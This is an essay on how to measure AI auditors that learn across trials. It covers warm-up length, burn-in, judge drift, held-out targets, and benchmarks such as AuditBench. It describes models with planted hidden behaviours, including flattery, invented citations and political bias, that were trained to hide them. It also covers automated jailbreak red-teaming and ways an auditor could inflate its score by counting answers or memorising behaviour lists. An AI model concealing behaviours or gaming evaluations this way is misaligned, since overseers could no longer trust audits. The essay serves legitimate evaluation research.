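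An agent that has learned a wrong rule may not correct it when it sees new evidence. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents trade in simulated markets for three episodes under one market pattern, then two under another. They tested nine ways of carrying experience forward. After correction for the number of comparisons, none helped agents adapt to the change reliably better than keeping no experience.

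People stop testing too. In Model Auditor, one of the two highest-scoring human players sent 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 probes in five episodes, and the other sent 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. The records don't show whether they were confident, bored or frustrated.

An auditor of the refund chatbot could get stuck in the same way. If one correct answer about a sale kettle led it to conclude that the chatbot handled sale goods correctly, it might never test a question about a faulty one. Its hit rate would level off, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. In the formula, p_end is only the hit rate this auditor reaches given what it has concluded. Another run, or another auditor, may level off much higher.

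### What else makes a curve rise

Scores may rise because later trials are easier. The Naive agents in Learn2Play Bench carry nothing from one episode to the next, so any gain they show must have a cause other than learning from earlier episodes. The table gives their learning gains in three games whose details change between episodes, and over the whole benchmark.

| Game | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
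|---|---|---|---|
| Model Auditor | −1.2 ± 28.4 | −5.0 ± 0.0 | +35.5 ± 13.5 |
| Roommates | −21.4 ± 37.8 | −64.3 ± 0.0 | −26.1 ± 33.0 |
| Butterfly | −10.6 ± 17.6 | −19.0 ± 22.1 | −27.1 ± 17.7 |
| All 20 games | +0.3 ± 4.3 | −5.1 ± 2.8 | −0.1 ± 2.8 |

GPT-5 Mini had no memory, so its 35.5-point gain in Model Auditor must come from easier machines or luck, though it would look like rapid learning to anyone who didn't know that. In Roommates, where the agent divides nine tenants among three rooms, the scores of Opus 5 and two agents built on other models all fell by exactly 64.3 points in every run, which suggests that the later episodes had harder groups of tenants. Over all 20 games, the rises and falls nearly cancel for Kimi K3 and GPT-5 Mini, but an audit that covers one target or one type of failure can't rely on them cancelling.

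Lin and colleagues deal with this by sending an agent that never updates its memory through the same sequence of tasks and subtracting its score from the learning agent's score on the same test. They also test the learning agent with its stored lessons switched off, to see whether the lessons make any difference. One method, SkillOpt, beat the non-learning agent by 0.763 points on new tasks similar to those it had practised. But across all the new tasks, including less similar ones, switching off its lessons raised its score slightly, by 0.032 points, so the lessons seem to have contributed little overall.

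The equivalent for an audit is a second auditor that meets the same targets in the same order but gets no feedback, with computing time matched as in Skapars and Manino's comparison. *PATH-Bench* (2026) instead keeps one test task fixed and varies what the agent does beforehand, so any change in the expected score must come from the agent's history. But the auditor must not learn from the repeated test. Lin and colleagues prevent such learning by testing a copy of the agent whose memory can't change.

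An auditor may also improve by learning about one target without getting better at auditing in general. Li and colleagues compared models' learning slopes when a game repeated exactly and when its details changed but its rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's slope was 4.90 points per episode when the game repeated exactly and 2.23 when the details changed, so more than half of its improvement depended on seeing the same game again. Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51.

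The judge can change during a long audit, particularly if it is a commercial model whose developer updates it. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) had two versions of Google's Gemini score the same answers and summaries. The newer version gave higher average scores on eight of nine criteria, by up to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the refund shop's scale of 1 to 10, the largest increase would be about 0.6 of a point. That would turn some 6s into 7s, which the shop counts as failures, so the hit rate would rise even though neither the auditor nor the chatbot had changed.

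Yitao Li proposes having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of items that humans have already scored. The auditor and target can't affect these items, so a shift in the items' scores must come from the judge. With 200 items and frequent re-scoring, this method detected the change of judge version in 60 of 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and less frequent re-scoring, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset, so a small set may falsely suggest that the judge hasn't changed.

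Updates to a judge model don't always push scores in the same direction, and some make the judge useless. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave the same machine-learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three models. Qwen 3.6 scored them about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. A judge like that would make any auditor's learning curve look flat, even if the auditor were improving.

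A fixed judge can agree less with people as the cases it scores change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". A learning auditor changes those cases by design. If the shop checked its judge only on simple questions about return periods, it doesn't know how well the judge handles the more complicated complaints the auditor has learned to write by trial 40. People therefore need to check a sample of late trials as well as early ones.

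Dropping weak runs can also produce a rising curve. Suppose five auditors are 80% accurate throughout and five others are 40% accurate, for an average of 60%. If the engineer abandons the weaker five after 20 trials, the average rises to 80%, although no auditor has learned anything.

The human results in Learn2Play Bench depend heavily on which players are counted. Between 21 and 30 people played each game. The best player in each game had an average learning gain of 21.6 points, compared with 10.4 across all eligible players. The best players' maximum of 84.3 was higher than any agent's, but the maximum for all players was 43.6, lower than for 30 of the 31 agent configurations. An audit that reports only its best runs will exaggerate learning in the same way, so its curve should include every run that began, and the report should note when and why any run stopped.

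## Why auditors are given warm-up trials, and how long these should last

The simplest way to deal with a rising learning curve is to leave its early part out of the score. An engineer might give an auditor 50 trials, treat the first 20 as a warm-up and report its accuracy over the other 30. Supporters argue that early errors often have little to do with how well an auditor can judge a target. The auditor of the refund chatbot may begin without knowing how to word its verdict, what the judge's scores mean, or whether the chatbot needs an order number before it will discuss a refund. An engineer who plans to use the same auditor for months and keep its memory wants to know how well it works once it has learned these things. Counting the opening trials would mix one-off early errors into the estimate of its accuracy in later audits.

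Psychologists, simulation engineers and statisticians have used warm-ups for decades, and they have run into problems that auditors share.

### Practice trials in experiments on people

People often improve at a test just by taking it. In the control group of *Failure to account for practice effects leads to clinical misinterpretation*, 13 people took the same cognitive tests four times. Their average score on a word-learning test rose from 46 to 61 the second time, then to 65 and 67. On a test of repeating digits, their average stayed at 7. A doctor who tested patients once before surgery and once after could easily mistake the improvement in word learning for a benefit of the surgery.

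Psychologists therefore let people practise before scoring begins. In *An Exploratory Study of the Short‐Term Association of Resistance Training*, each task began with a fixed practice block, and participants got no feedback in the scored blocks. Withholding feedback removes one source of further learning. An auditor that still receives scores after its warm-up keeps improving, so its later trials, like its earlier ones, measure a skill that is still changing.

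An auditor also learns more than the format from practice. *Avoid or Embrace?*, which discusses trials of treatments to prevent Alzheimer's disease, points out that people also pick up test strategies and change their effort and expectations. Similarly, an auditor that discovers in trial 12 that questions combining two refund rules expose more errors has become better at auditing, and its earlier failures weren't just due to unfamiliarity with the format. Those failures return whenever an engineer clears the auditor's memory, so a warm-up is most justified when the auditor keeps what it learned.

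### Deleting the start of a simulation

When a simulated bank opens with no customers, the first waits are unusually short. So an engineer who wants to know the typical wait runs the simulation until the queue looks normal and deletes the earlier records. In *Automating Warm-up Length Estimation*, Hoad, Robinson and Davies found 44 methods for deciding how much to delete.

In Welch's method, one of the more popular, the engineer averages several runs observation by observation, smooths the result with a moving average, and judges by eye where the curve becomes flat. With ten runs of an auditor, the engineer would average the ten results from trial 1, then the ten from trial 2, and so on. Hoad and colleagues rejected the method because they wanted to automate the process and it relies on a person's judgement.

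The MSER rule needs no such judgement. It deletes the first d of n observations, choosing the d that minimises

(1/(n − d)²) · Σ (Y_i − Ȳ)²,

where the sum runs over the observations that remain, Y_i is the value of each one and Ȳ is their average. Deleting unusual early values makes the sum smaller, but every deletion also leaves less data, which makes the factor in front larger. MSER-5 applies the rule to averages of five observations at a time. Hoad and colleagues tested six shortlisted methods on artificial data whose true cut-off they knew, and only MSER-5 did well enough for further testing. They reject any cut-off that falls in the second half of the data and collect more, since the simulation may not have settled yet.

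The rule works badly on short series of right-or-wrong verdicts. If a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the formula becomes p(1 − p)/(n − d), where p is the share of the remaining verdicts that are correct. This equals zero whenever the remaining verdicts are all correct, so the rule tends to put the cut-off just before a lucky streak at the end of the run. An auditor that is 80% accurate throughout will get its last ten verdicts right in about one run in nine. In a 20-trial run that ended this way, deleting everything up to the last mistake would reduce the formula to zero and give the auditor a score of 100%. Welch's method suits audits better, provided the engineer has enough runs to average.

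### Burn-in

Markov chain Monte Carlo samples from probability distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. A computer takes a random walk through the possible values, in which each step depends on the current position. If the walk starts somewhere very unlikely, its early steps misrepresent the distribution, and many analysts discard them, a practice called burn-in.

Charles Geyer criticises the practice in the *Handbook of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*. A walk that starts in a typical place needs no burn-in, so he would start each new run where the previous one ended. He adds that the error caused by a bad start shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the run, while random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the start hardly matters in a long enough run. But audits are short enough for it to matter. If the refund auditor climbs from 50% accuracy towards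 80% over 50 trials, as in the earlier example, the early trials lower its average to about 6 points below 80%, and the random error is also about 6 points.

The comparison with an auditor has a more basic flaw, because a Markov chain has no memory. As *MCMC burn-in* (2016) explains, a chain that took a thousand steps to reach a point behaves from then on exactly like one that started there. An auditor's next probe, however, can depend on everything in its history, so two auditors that are both 75% accurate at trial 20 may get very different results later. One may have found the right rule, while the other is using a wrong rule that happens to have worked on most targets so far. Statisticians can also build a chain so that it will eventually settle into the distribution they want, but there is no such guarantee for an auditor.

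Some sampling software does learn, which makes it a closer comparison. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, recommend letting the sampler learn its settings during the warm-up, then freezing them and counting only the later draws. *Burn-in for MCMC, why we prefer the term warm-up* (2017) quotes a textbook by Richard McElreath that distinguishes burn-in from warm-up. Burn-in removes the influence of the starting point, whereas the warm-up in Stan, a widely used statistics program, adapts the sampler.

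### Discarding, setting a threshold and training

When an audit report mentions a "warm-up", the engineer may have discarded some trials, used them to set a threshold, or used them to train the auditor. Each affects the score differently.

The simplest way to handle warm-up trials is to discard them. The auditor runs them like any others, and the engineer leaves their results out of the average.

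If the auditor rates each chatbot's suspiciousness from 1 to 10 instead of calling it "flawed" or "sound", the engineer needs a threshold for which ratings count as "flawed", and the warm-up trials can help set it. Stan's *hmc algorithm parameters* describes a similar use of warm-up, in which the program adjusts its step size until it accepts a target share of steps. Trials used this way can't also count towards accuracy. Suppose that the ratings are random, half of them high and half low, and that the engineer uses ten trials to decide whether high or low ratings indicate a flaw. The better of the two readings will be right on 62% of those ten trials on average, but on only 50% of later ones.

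In machine learning, a warm-up usually means training. The automated red-teaming systems *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) and *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) both train the auditor in a stage called a warm-up. Jailbreak-R1's warm-up changes the auditor's weights, while AutoDAN-Turbo's fills a written store of strategies. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) has a "warm start" before reinforcement learning, which teaches a simulated hostile user to stay in its role and a monitor to use the required categories and format. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), on hateful memes, also has a warm-up that trains a model on worked examples first. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) uses the word for a learning-rate warm-up, in which the changes to the model's weights start small and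 grow, with no separate trials.

If the opening trials trained the auditor, the engineer is right to leave them out of the score but should include them in the reported amount of training. The targets used in those trials are also no longer held-out, because they helped shape the auditor.

AI auditing appears to have no agreed rule for how many opening trials to discard, or whether to discard any. A related benchmark, *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), sets the boundary between learning and testing in advance. Its agents go through a set of learning sessions, then the researchers freeze the accumulated record and run separate test sessions.

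### A coin-flipper with 54.4% accuracy

Without a rule for how long the warm-up lasts, an author can choose its length after seeing the results. For example, if an auditor tosses a coin for every verdict in 20 trials, its author can report its accuracy over all 20 or only the last 10, whichever is higher.

Let A be the number of correct verdicts in the first ten trials and B the number in the last ten. Accuracy is (A + B)/20 over the whole run and B/10 over the last ten trials. The author therefore reports the last ten only when B is larger than A, which adds (B − A)/20 to the score. The reported accuracy is

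(A + B)/20 + max(B − A, 0)/20.

The whole-run accuracy, (A + B)/20, averages 50%. The extra amount depends on the gap between the halves. A and B follow the same distribution, so B is ahead as often as A is, and by as much on average. The average of max(B − A, 0) is therefore half the average of |B − A|.

The average gap comes from a small trick. Add the correct verdicts in the last ten trials to the wrong verdicts in the first ten, which gives B + (10 − A). Each of the 20 trials adds one to this total with probability one half, so the total behaves like the number of heads in 20 tosses, and |B − A| is its distance from 10. The average distance is

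10 · C(20, 10)/2²⁰ = 10 × 184,756/1,048,576 = 1.762,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to get exactly ten heads in 20 tosses. Half of 1.762, divided by 20, is 0.044. The expected reported accuracy is therefore 54.4%, though the auditor has no skill.

In 41% of runs, the auditor scores higher on the last ten trials than on all 20, and the scores reported from those runs average 60.7%. These reports would not look suspicious, because ten warm-up trials out of 20 is a reasonable choice. Averaging over many runs does not help if the author chooses separately for each one, because the average reported score stays at 54.4%. Making a single choice for ten runs together would reduce the expected score to 51.4%. An author who chose separately for each run and could also report only the first ten trials, perhaps arguing that a long history confused the auditor later, would reach 58.8%.

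A formal rule can also introduce a bias if it uses the data that go into the score. Cowles, Roberts and Rosenthal (1997) analysed a simple rule of this kind in *Possible biases induced by MCMC convergence diagnostics*. The rule waits until two consecutive blocks of data have almost the same average, then uses the latest block as the estimate. If an auditor were always 80% accurate, and the rule used blocks of five trials and required an exact match, the expected score would be about 83%. High-scoring blocks are more likely to match because an 80% auditor most often gets four or five out of five.

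The same researchers also tested a widely used diagnostic on 300 simulated chains that needed no burn-in. Depending on the settings, it discarded data from 41 to 49 of them. Estimates from those chains weren't systematically too high or too low, but the mean squared error for one quantity was 33% to 125% higher than in the full set. Some of that increase may have come from the chains themselves, because unusual chains are more likely to trigger the diagnostic.

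Choosing which round to report after a run has finished would inflate an auditor's reported accuracy, but it does less harm when the aim is to find a failure. Skapars and Manino tuned their method with one random seed and reported results from others, but they chose the round afterwards, which suits a search for the most revealing conversation.

### Choosing the length in advance

Cowles and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off from pilot runs, fixing it, and then applying it to a fresh run. For the refund chatbot, an engineer could make practice copies with other planted errors, such as a wrong deadline for returns, and run ten new auditors on them. The engineer would then use Welch's method to estimate how many trials it takes for their average accuracy to level off. That number would become the cut-off for a run with a new auditor and new targets, and the engineer would not change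 it after seeing the scores.

A longer warm-up removes more of the early errors but leaves fewer trials to average. The table shows the effect for the refund auditor that climbs from 50% towards 80% in a 50-trial run. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the reported score and 80%, in percentage points.

| Trials discarded | Trials scored | Expected score | Typical error, one run | Typical error, average of ten runs |
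|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 74.0% | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 40 | 77.3% | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 30 | 78.7% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 20 | 79.4% | 9.1 | 2.9 |
| 40 | 10 | 79.7% | 12.7 | 4.0 |

With one run, discarding ten trials is the best of these choices. With ten runs, discarding 20 is better, because averaging the runs reduces random error but not the early mistakes they all share. *Nested R̂* (2021) makes the same point about Markov chains, where running more chains generally doesn't allow a shorter warm-up.

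A fixed fraction is only a starting point for setting the length of a warm-up. Margossian and Gelman suggest using about half of each chain. In one of Cowles and colleagues' calculations, discarding the first 20% of a 1,000-step chain gave the smallest expected error. The best share was close to zero for a chain that moved faster, and about 45% for another. *Performing the Method of Replication-Deletion*, part of an online simulation textbook, gives the rule of thumb that the whole run should be ten times as long as the part deleted. By that rule, an auditor with a 20-trial warm-up would need a run of 200 trials.

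Earlier studies can replace a pilot if they used the same task. *Gamified assessment of cognitive performance during moderate hypoxia* gave participants a familiarisation session and three daily practice sessions, because previous work had found that learning levelled off after four sessions. But *Cognition and Neuropsychological Changes at Altitude*, a review, found only three articles that used extensive practice to try to reach a plateau before testing.

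An engineer can also shorten the warm-up by giving the auditor less to learn. *Leveraging Sparsity to Improve No-U-Turn Sampling Efficiency for Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2026) works out in advance some of what a sampler normally has to learn, and cuts the warm-up from the usual 1,000 steps to 150 after checking how quickly ten chains settled. An engineer can similarly put the verdict format, the scoring scale and a worked example in the auditor's instructions. If early errors come from unfamiliarity with the format, this should remove many of them without discarding any trials. If most of the errors remain, the auditor was probably still learning how to audit.

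A cut-off fixed in advance may still be a poor one, so the report should also show the scores for several others and mark the one chosen beforehand. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how agents behave towards one another in games, made a similar check. It ran 50 episodes for each pairing and found that the ranking from the first 30 almost matched the final one, with a rank correlation above 0.95. For an auditor, scores of 74%, 77% and 79% as the warm-up lengthens would suggest learning, provided there are enough runs to rule out chance. Readers have good reason to distrust a result that appears at only one cut-off.

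### Cost, new targets and auditors that never settle

Discarded trials still cost money. A 20-trial warm-up uses 40% of the queries in a 50-trial run, and ten separate runs would use 200 queries on warm-up alone. Supporters reply that the records of unscored trials can still be used. Margossian and Gelman suggest saving the warm-up to diagnose problems. *Temporal Dynamics of Subtle Cognitive Change* describes practice sessions run partly to collect data for measuring the practice effect directly. The developer should also fix any real failure the auditor finds during warm-up. The expense is easiest to justify when the same auditor will perform many audits after practising.

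A new target may force the auditor to start learning again. Claude Sonnet 5's results in Learn2Play Bench showed that much of what an agent learns may apply only to the case it practised on. The time needed to learn can also vary. In *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning* (2025), a small prediction model, trained while an agent worked, needed three to five tasks to warm up when the agent used GPT-4.1-mini and eight to ten when it used DeepSeek models, which took more tasks to produce enough training data.

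One answer is to keep the general lessons and add a short warm-up for each target. *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) describes a statistical version of this. The method fits a model to all the data, then reuses the sampler's settings to refit it many times with part of the data left out, discarding only a very short warm-up each time. Each refit closely resembles the original problem, so the approach should work for an auditor that moves between versions of one refund chatbot. For a chatbot with different rules and tools, the engineer would need new pilot runs to find out how much the auditor must relearn.

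The most serious objection is that the auditor may never settle. Software engineers long assumed that a program running on a virtual machine would settle at a steady speed. A virtual machine lets the same code run on many kinds of computer, and it often speeds up as it translates the most heavily used parts into faster instructions, so engineers usually discard the slow start when they measure its speed. *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold* (Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption by running small, predictable programs 2,000 times in a row and repeating this 30 times, rebooting before each repetition. Depending on the computer and its operating system, only 30.0% to 43.5% of the pairings of program and virtual machine consistently reached a steady peak speed. Others slowed down, never settled or behaved differently from one repetition to the next.

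Those results make it risky to assume that an auditor will settle, since language models are much less predictable than these programs, though they don't show how often auditors do. Relying on pilot runs is also risky because, as Barrett and colleagues note, a cut-off that works in a few early runs may come too soon in later ones. They instead looked for shifts in each run's speed and classified the run as a warm-up, flat, a slowdown or unsettled. Fifty right-or-wrong verdicts contain too little information to classify a single run reliably this way, but an average over many runs may reveal the pattern. If the average never flattens, the engineer can still report "accuracy over trials 21 to 50", but shouldn't call it the accuracy of a fully practised auditor.

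A flat curve doesn't prove that an auditor has finished warming up either. Geyer describes samplers that seemed to have settled until, after weeks of running, they found a new region and the results changed radically. An auditor that has stopped testing a wrong rule can look just as stable. Margossian and Gelman recommend running a sampler from several starting points and comparing the results, but Geyer warns that agreement can be falsely reassuring if no run starts in the region they all miss. Agreement among ten runs of one auditor is especially likely to mislead, because they all begin with the same weights and instructions. An auditor built on another model is a better check, since it may try a test that the others have all stopped running.

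## The case for freezing the auditor and testing it on new targets

A warm-up keeps the early trials out of the score, but the auditor may keep learning during the later ones. Supporters of a stricter design want the learning to end before scoring begins, and they want the scored targets to be new. They argue that an auditor told after every verdict whether it was right learns about the test as well as about auditing. If it scores 80% by trial 40, some of that may be skill at questioning chatbots, and some may be familiarity with how this engineer plants errors, which won't help with the next chatbot.

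A frozen auditor keeps the same instructions, memory and weights throughout scoring. Its tools and background material should stay the same too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different resources for auditing coding agents, measured how the judge's scores changed, and concluded that the results can be sensitive to the context an auditor receives. Adding background notes halfway through scoring could therefore change the result even if the model stays the same.

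### What the test itself can teach

An auditor can learn how often the answer is "flawed". If sixteen of twenty refund chatbots contain the planted error and the auditor receives the right answer after each audit, it will soon learn that "flawed" is usually correct.

Planting the error in exactly ten of the twenty doesn't solve this, because an auditor that knows the total can count, as a card player does. If six of the first eight copies were flawed, only four of the remaining twelve can be, so "sound" is the better guess. An auditor that always names whichever kind has more copies left will get, on average,

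9.5 + 2¹⁹/C(20, 10) = 12.3

verdicts right out of 20. That is 62% accuracy without asking a single question. The engineer can prevent counting by tossing a coin for each copy and keeping the right answers back until scoring is over. Reporting accuracy separately for flawed and sound copies also exposes an auditor that gives the same answer every time.

The order of the copies may also give the auditor clues. If the engineer puts the obvious errors first and the subtle ones last, the auditor can learn which kind to look for at each stage. Shuffling the copies before every run removes this pattern.

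The test builder's own habits are harder to remove, since the builder may be unaware of them. An engineer might begin every planted rule with "Please note", and the flawed chatbots might then repeat the phrase to customers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a trace of this kind in its own targets, which were models with planted behaviours. In 20.3% of the transcripts scanned, the target finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. Nearly all of these came from models trained with one method, and the cause was a mistake in the training data. An auditor that received the right answers could have learned to treat the invented replies as a sign of tampering, without finding any hidden behaviour. The researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, which cut the rate in the worst model from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%.

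Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) encountered a similar problem in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained small neural networks as auditors, partly to detect when a developer had swapped the target's real response for its response to a different input. In an early version, the target had very low confidence on the swapped inputs, so the confidence score alone was enough to detect almost every swap. The researchers then chose swaps with about the same confidence as the honest responses. For the refund chatbot, the engineer could add harmless rules to the sound copies, written in the same style as the planted errors, and check whether a simple word count can still distinguish the two groups.

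An auditor that tests the same target twice may remember the answer. Changing the target's name may not prevent this. Goyal and colleagues also rescaled each target's internal values separately, because the overall size of those values could have identified the model. When an auditor sees only text, the engineer should score each copy once and keep all versions of a planted error in the same set, either training or test.

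### How new the targets need to be

Suppose an auditor has practised on refund chatbots that state the wrong deadline for returns. The easiest test keeps those chatbots and changes only the customers' questions. A harder test uses new copies of the chatbots with other wrong deadlines. The engineer could go further by planting a different kind of error, such as revealing another customer's address, or by producing the errors through training instead of editing the model's instructions. Each step removes something the auditor could have relied on, such as remembered replies or traces of how the chatbots were built, so its accuracy may fall at each one.

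Goyal and colleagues used different splits for their three audits, plus an extra test for the third.

| Audit | Prompts used for scoring | Targets used for scoring | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Same as in training | 253 new models | Same |
| Detecting swapped responses | About 320 new inputs | About 240 new models | Same |
| Detecting lies | New statements | Same four language models | Same |
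| Detecting other kinds of lies | New situations | Same language models | New |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. To audit this gap, the researchers trained the auditor on 1,155 models, used 242 others to choose its settings and tested it on another 253. But every model received the same sets of queries, so the result doesn't show how well the auditor would work with different queries. The audit for swapped responses is stricter because both the models and the inputs used for testing differ from those used in training.

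In the lie-detection data, each statement appears in 6 to 12 transcripts. The researchers split the data by statement, because splitting the transcripts at random could have put the same statement in both training and testing. But they trained a separate auditor for each language model and never tested an auditor on a new model.

Lie detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that the auditor gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5. With the most training data and full access to the target's internals, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new settings, where models changed their usual answer when the situation suggested a risk of harm, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

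More training data also widened this gap. Beyond about 560 transcripts, scores on new kinds of lies fell while scores on the familiar kind kept rising. A developer who tested only on familiar lies would have thought the extra training was still helping.

### AuditBench

Testing an auditor on models built in new ways takes a lot of work, because someone has to build the same flawed model in several ways. AuditBench does this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

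Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as behaving that way. Because the models often confessed when asked, the researchers also trained them not to, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning uses conversations with the confessions edited out. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 targets.

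The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a classifier model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The agent makes 16 separate runs for each target and tool.

| What the agent can use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
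| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a passage outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's answer. The helper model writes up to 100 prompts at a time, and without it these three tools did no better than chat alone. Honesty steering changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often claimed to have faults they didn't, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

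The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with supervised fine-tuning, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested text completion only on the easier models would greatly overestimate how well it works on the harder ones.

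Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which cover six behaviours and include no KTO models. The published averages appear to include these 12, so they aren't purely held-out results. One of the paper's two main examples also uses a model from the 12. In that example, a tool that reads the target's internals raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8. The other example is stronger evidence because its behaviour, giving only praise to Anthropic researchers, played no part in the tuning. Plain chat rarely found it, while user sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

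Another risk is that an auditor could memorise the list of behaviours, which is now public. It could then name ten of the fourteen every time and score 71%, higher than any tool in the table, without asking a question.

AuditBench's success rate also can't measure how often an auditor accuses a sound model, because every target has a planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this with an auditor that had no list to choose from. The auditor read 50 answers that unaltered Llama had given to direct questions, and correctly concluded in only 8% of samples that the model had no hidden quirk. The figure rose to about half under either of two other prompts. Held-out targets should therefore include sound models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two benign models alongside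 three saboteurs. A person working with an automated auditor judged all five correctly, which tossing a coin for each model would achieve once in 32 attempts.

The engineer also needs to check that the flawed targets actually show their planted flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against a standard fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B did. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If a planted behaviour rarely appears, an auditor may lose marks for correctly reporting that it found nothing.

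### An audit for padded answers

Some AI services charge by the token, so a dishonest provider can earn more by secretly making answers longer. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an audit to detect this and fixed its settings before testing it on new questions.

The auditor sends each question twice, in separate requests, and the second request adds an instruction encouraging a longer answer. An honest service should write much more in the second answer. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so its second answer will be only slightly longer, or even shorter.

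If L₀ and L₁ are the lengths of the two answers, the question scores 2 points when L₁ is no greater than L₀. It scores 1 point when the answer grows but

(L₁ − L₀)/(L₀ + 1) ≤ 0.60,

and 0 when it grows by more than that. If the first answer has 200 tokens, a second answer of 300 scores 1 point and one of 400 scores 0. The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and raises an alarm if the total is at least 3.

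The researchers chose the extra instruction, the 0.60 limit and the alarm level using only the QASC question set. They then applied these settings unchanged to 300 questions from another set, OpenBookQA. The test covered five methods of padding and four models, with the provider padding anything from none to all of its answers. The alarm rate averaged 85.1% over that whole range. False alarms averaged 0.02% when the honest service had no system prompt and 1.83% when its prompt told it to be a helpful assistant, though one model reached 7.3% with that prompt. The questions were new, but the researchers had studied the same models and padding methods when they designed the audit.

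Chen and colleagues also ran the auditor on 15 commercial services, and it raised alarms for seven. Nobody outside those services knows which of them pad their answers, so these results can't be checked. The researchers therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof of dishonesty.

The alarm level may not suit every model. The audit flagged seven of the ten services that advertised a GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 model and none of the four that advertised GPT-4o mini. Six of the seven only just reached the alarm level. Newer models may respond less to a request for length, even on an honest service. Sending the same questions directly to the models' developer would help check this.

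### Why held-out targets wear out

A target stays held-out only as long as its results don't influence the auditor. Suppose an engineer tests an auditor on 100 held-out chatbots, is disappointed by the score, rewrites the auditor's instructions and tests it again on the same 100. The auditor stays frozen during each test and never learns the right answers, but the first test's results still influence it through the engineer's choices.

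If every version of the auditor guesses at random, the best of ten will score about 58% on average, and the best of a hundred between 62% and 63%. Combining the versions can inflate the score much more. Using only their overall scores, the engineer could reverse all the verdicts of any version that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote. Random guessers' scores on these 100 chatbots differ from 50% by about 4 points on average, so each version would be right about 54% of the time after this adjustment. A majority vote of a hundred such versions would be right about 79% of the time on these chatbots, but only half the time on new ones.

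Some of Goyal and colleagues' charts have a milder form of this problem, because each point is the best of 64 runs on the test data. If the runs varied independently and followed a normal distribution, the best would lie about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Their line graphs show the average of all 64, which better indicates what a single auditor would achieve.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork and colleagues, proposes a way to slow this wear. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, tests each version of the auditor on the held-out targets without showing them to the engineer. It then compares the auditor's accuracy on those targets with its accuracy on the practice ones. If the difference is below a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it reports the practice accuracy, and the engineer learns very little about the held-out targets.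 If the difference is larger, it reports the held-out accuracy with some noise and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The protection depends heavily on the number of held-out targets. With n targets, a budget of B and a noise level of σ, replacing one target can change the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most

e^(2B/(σn)).

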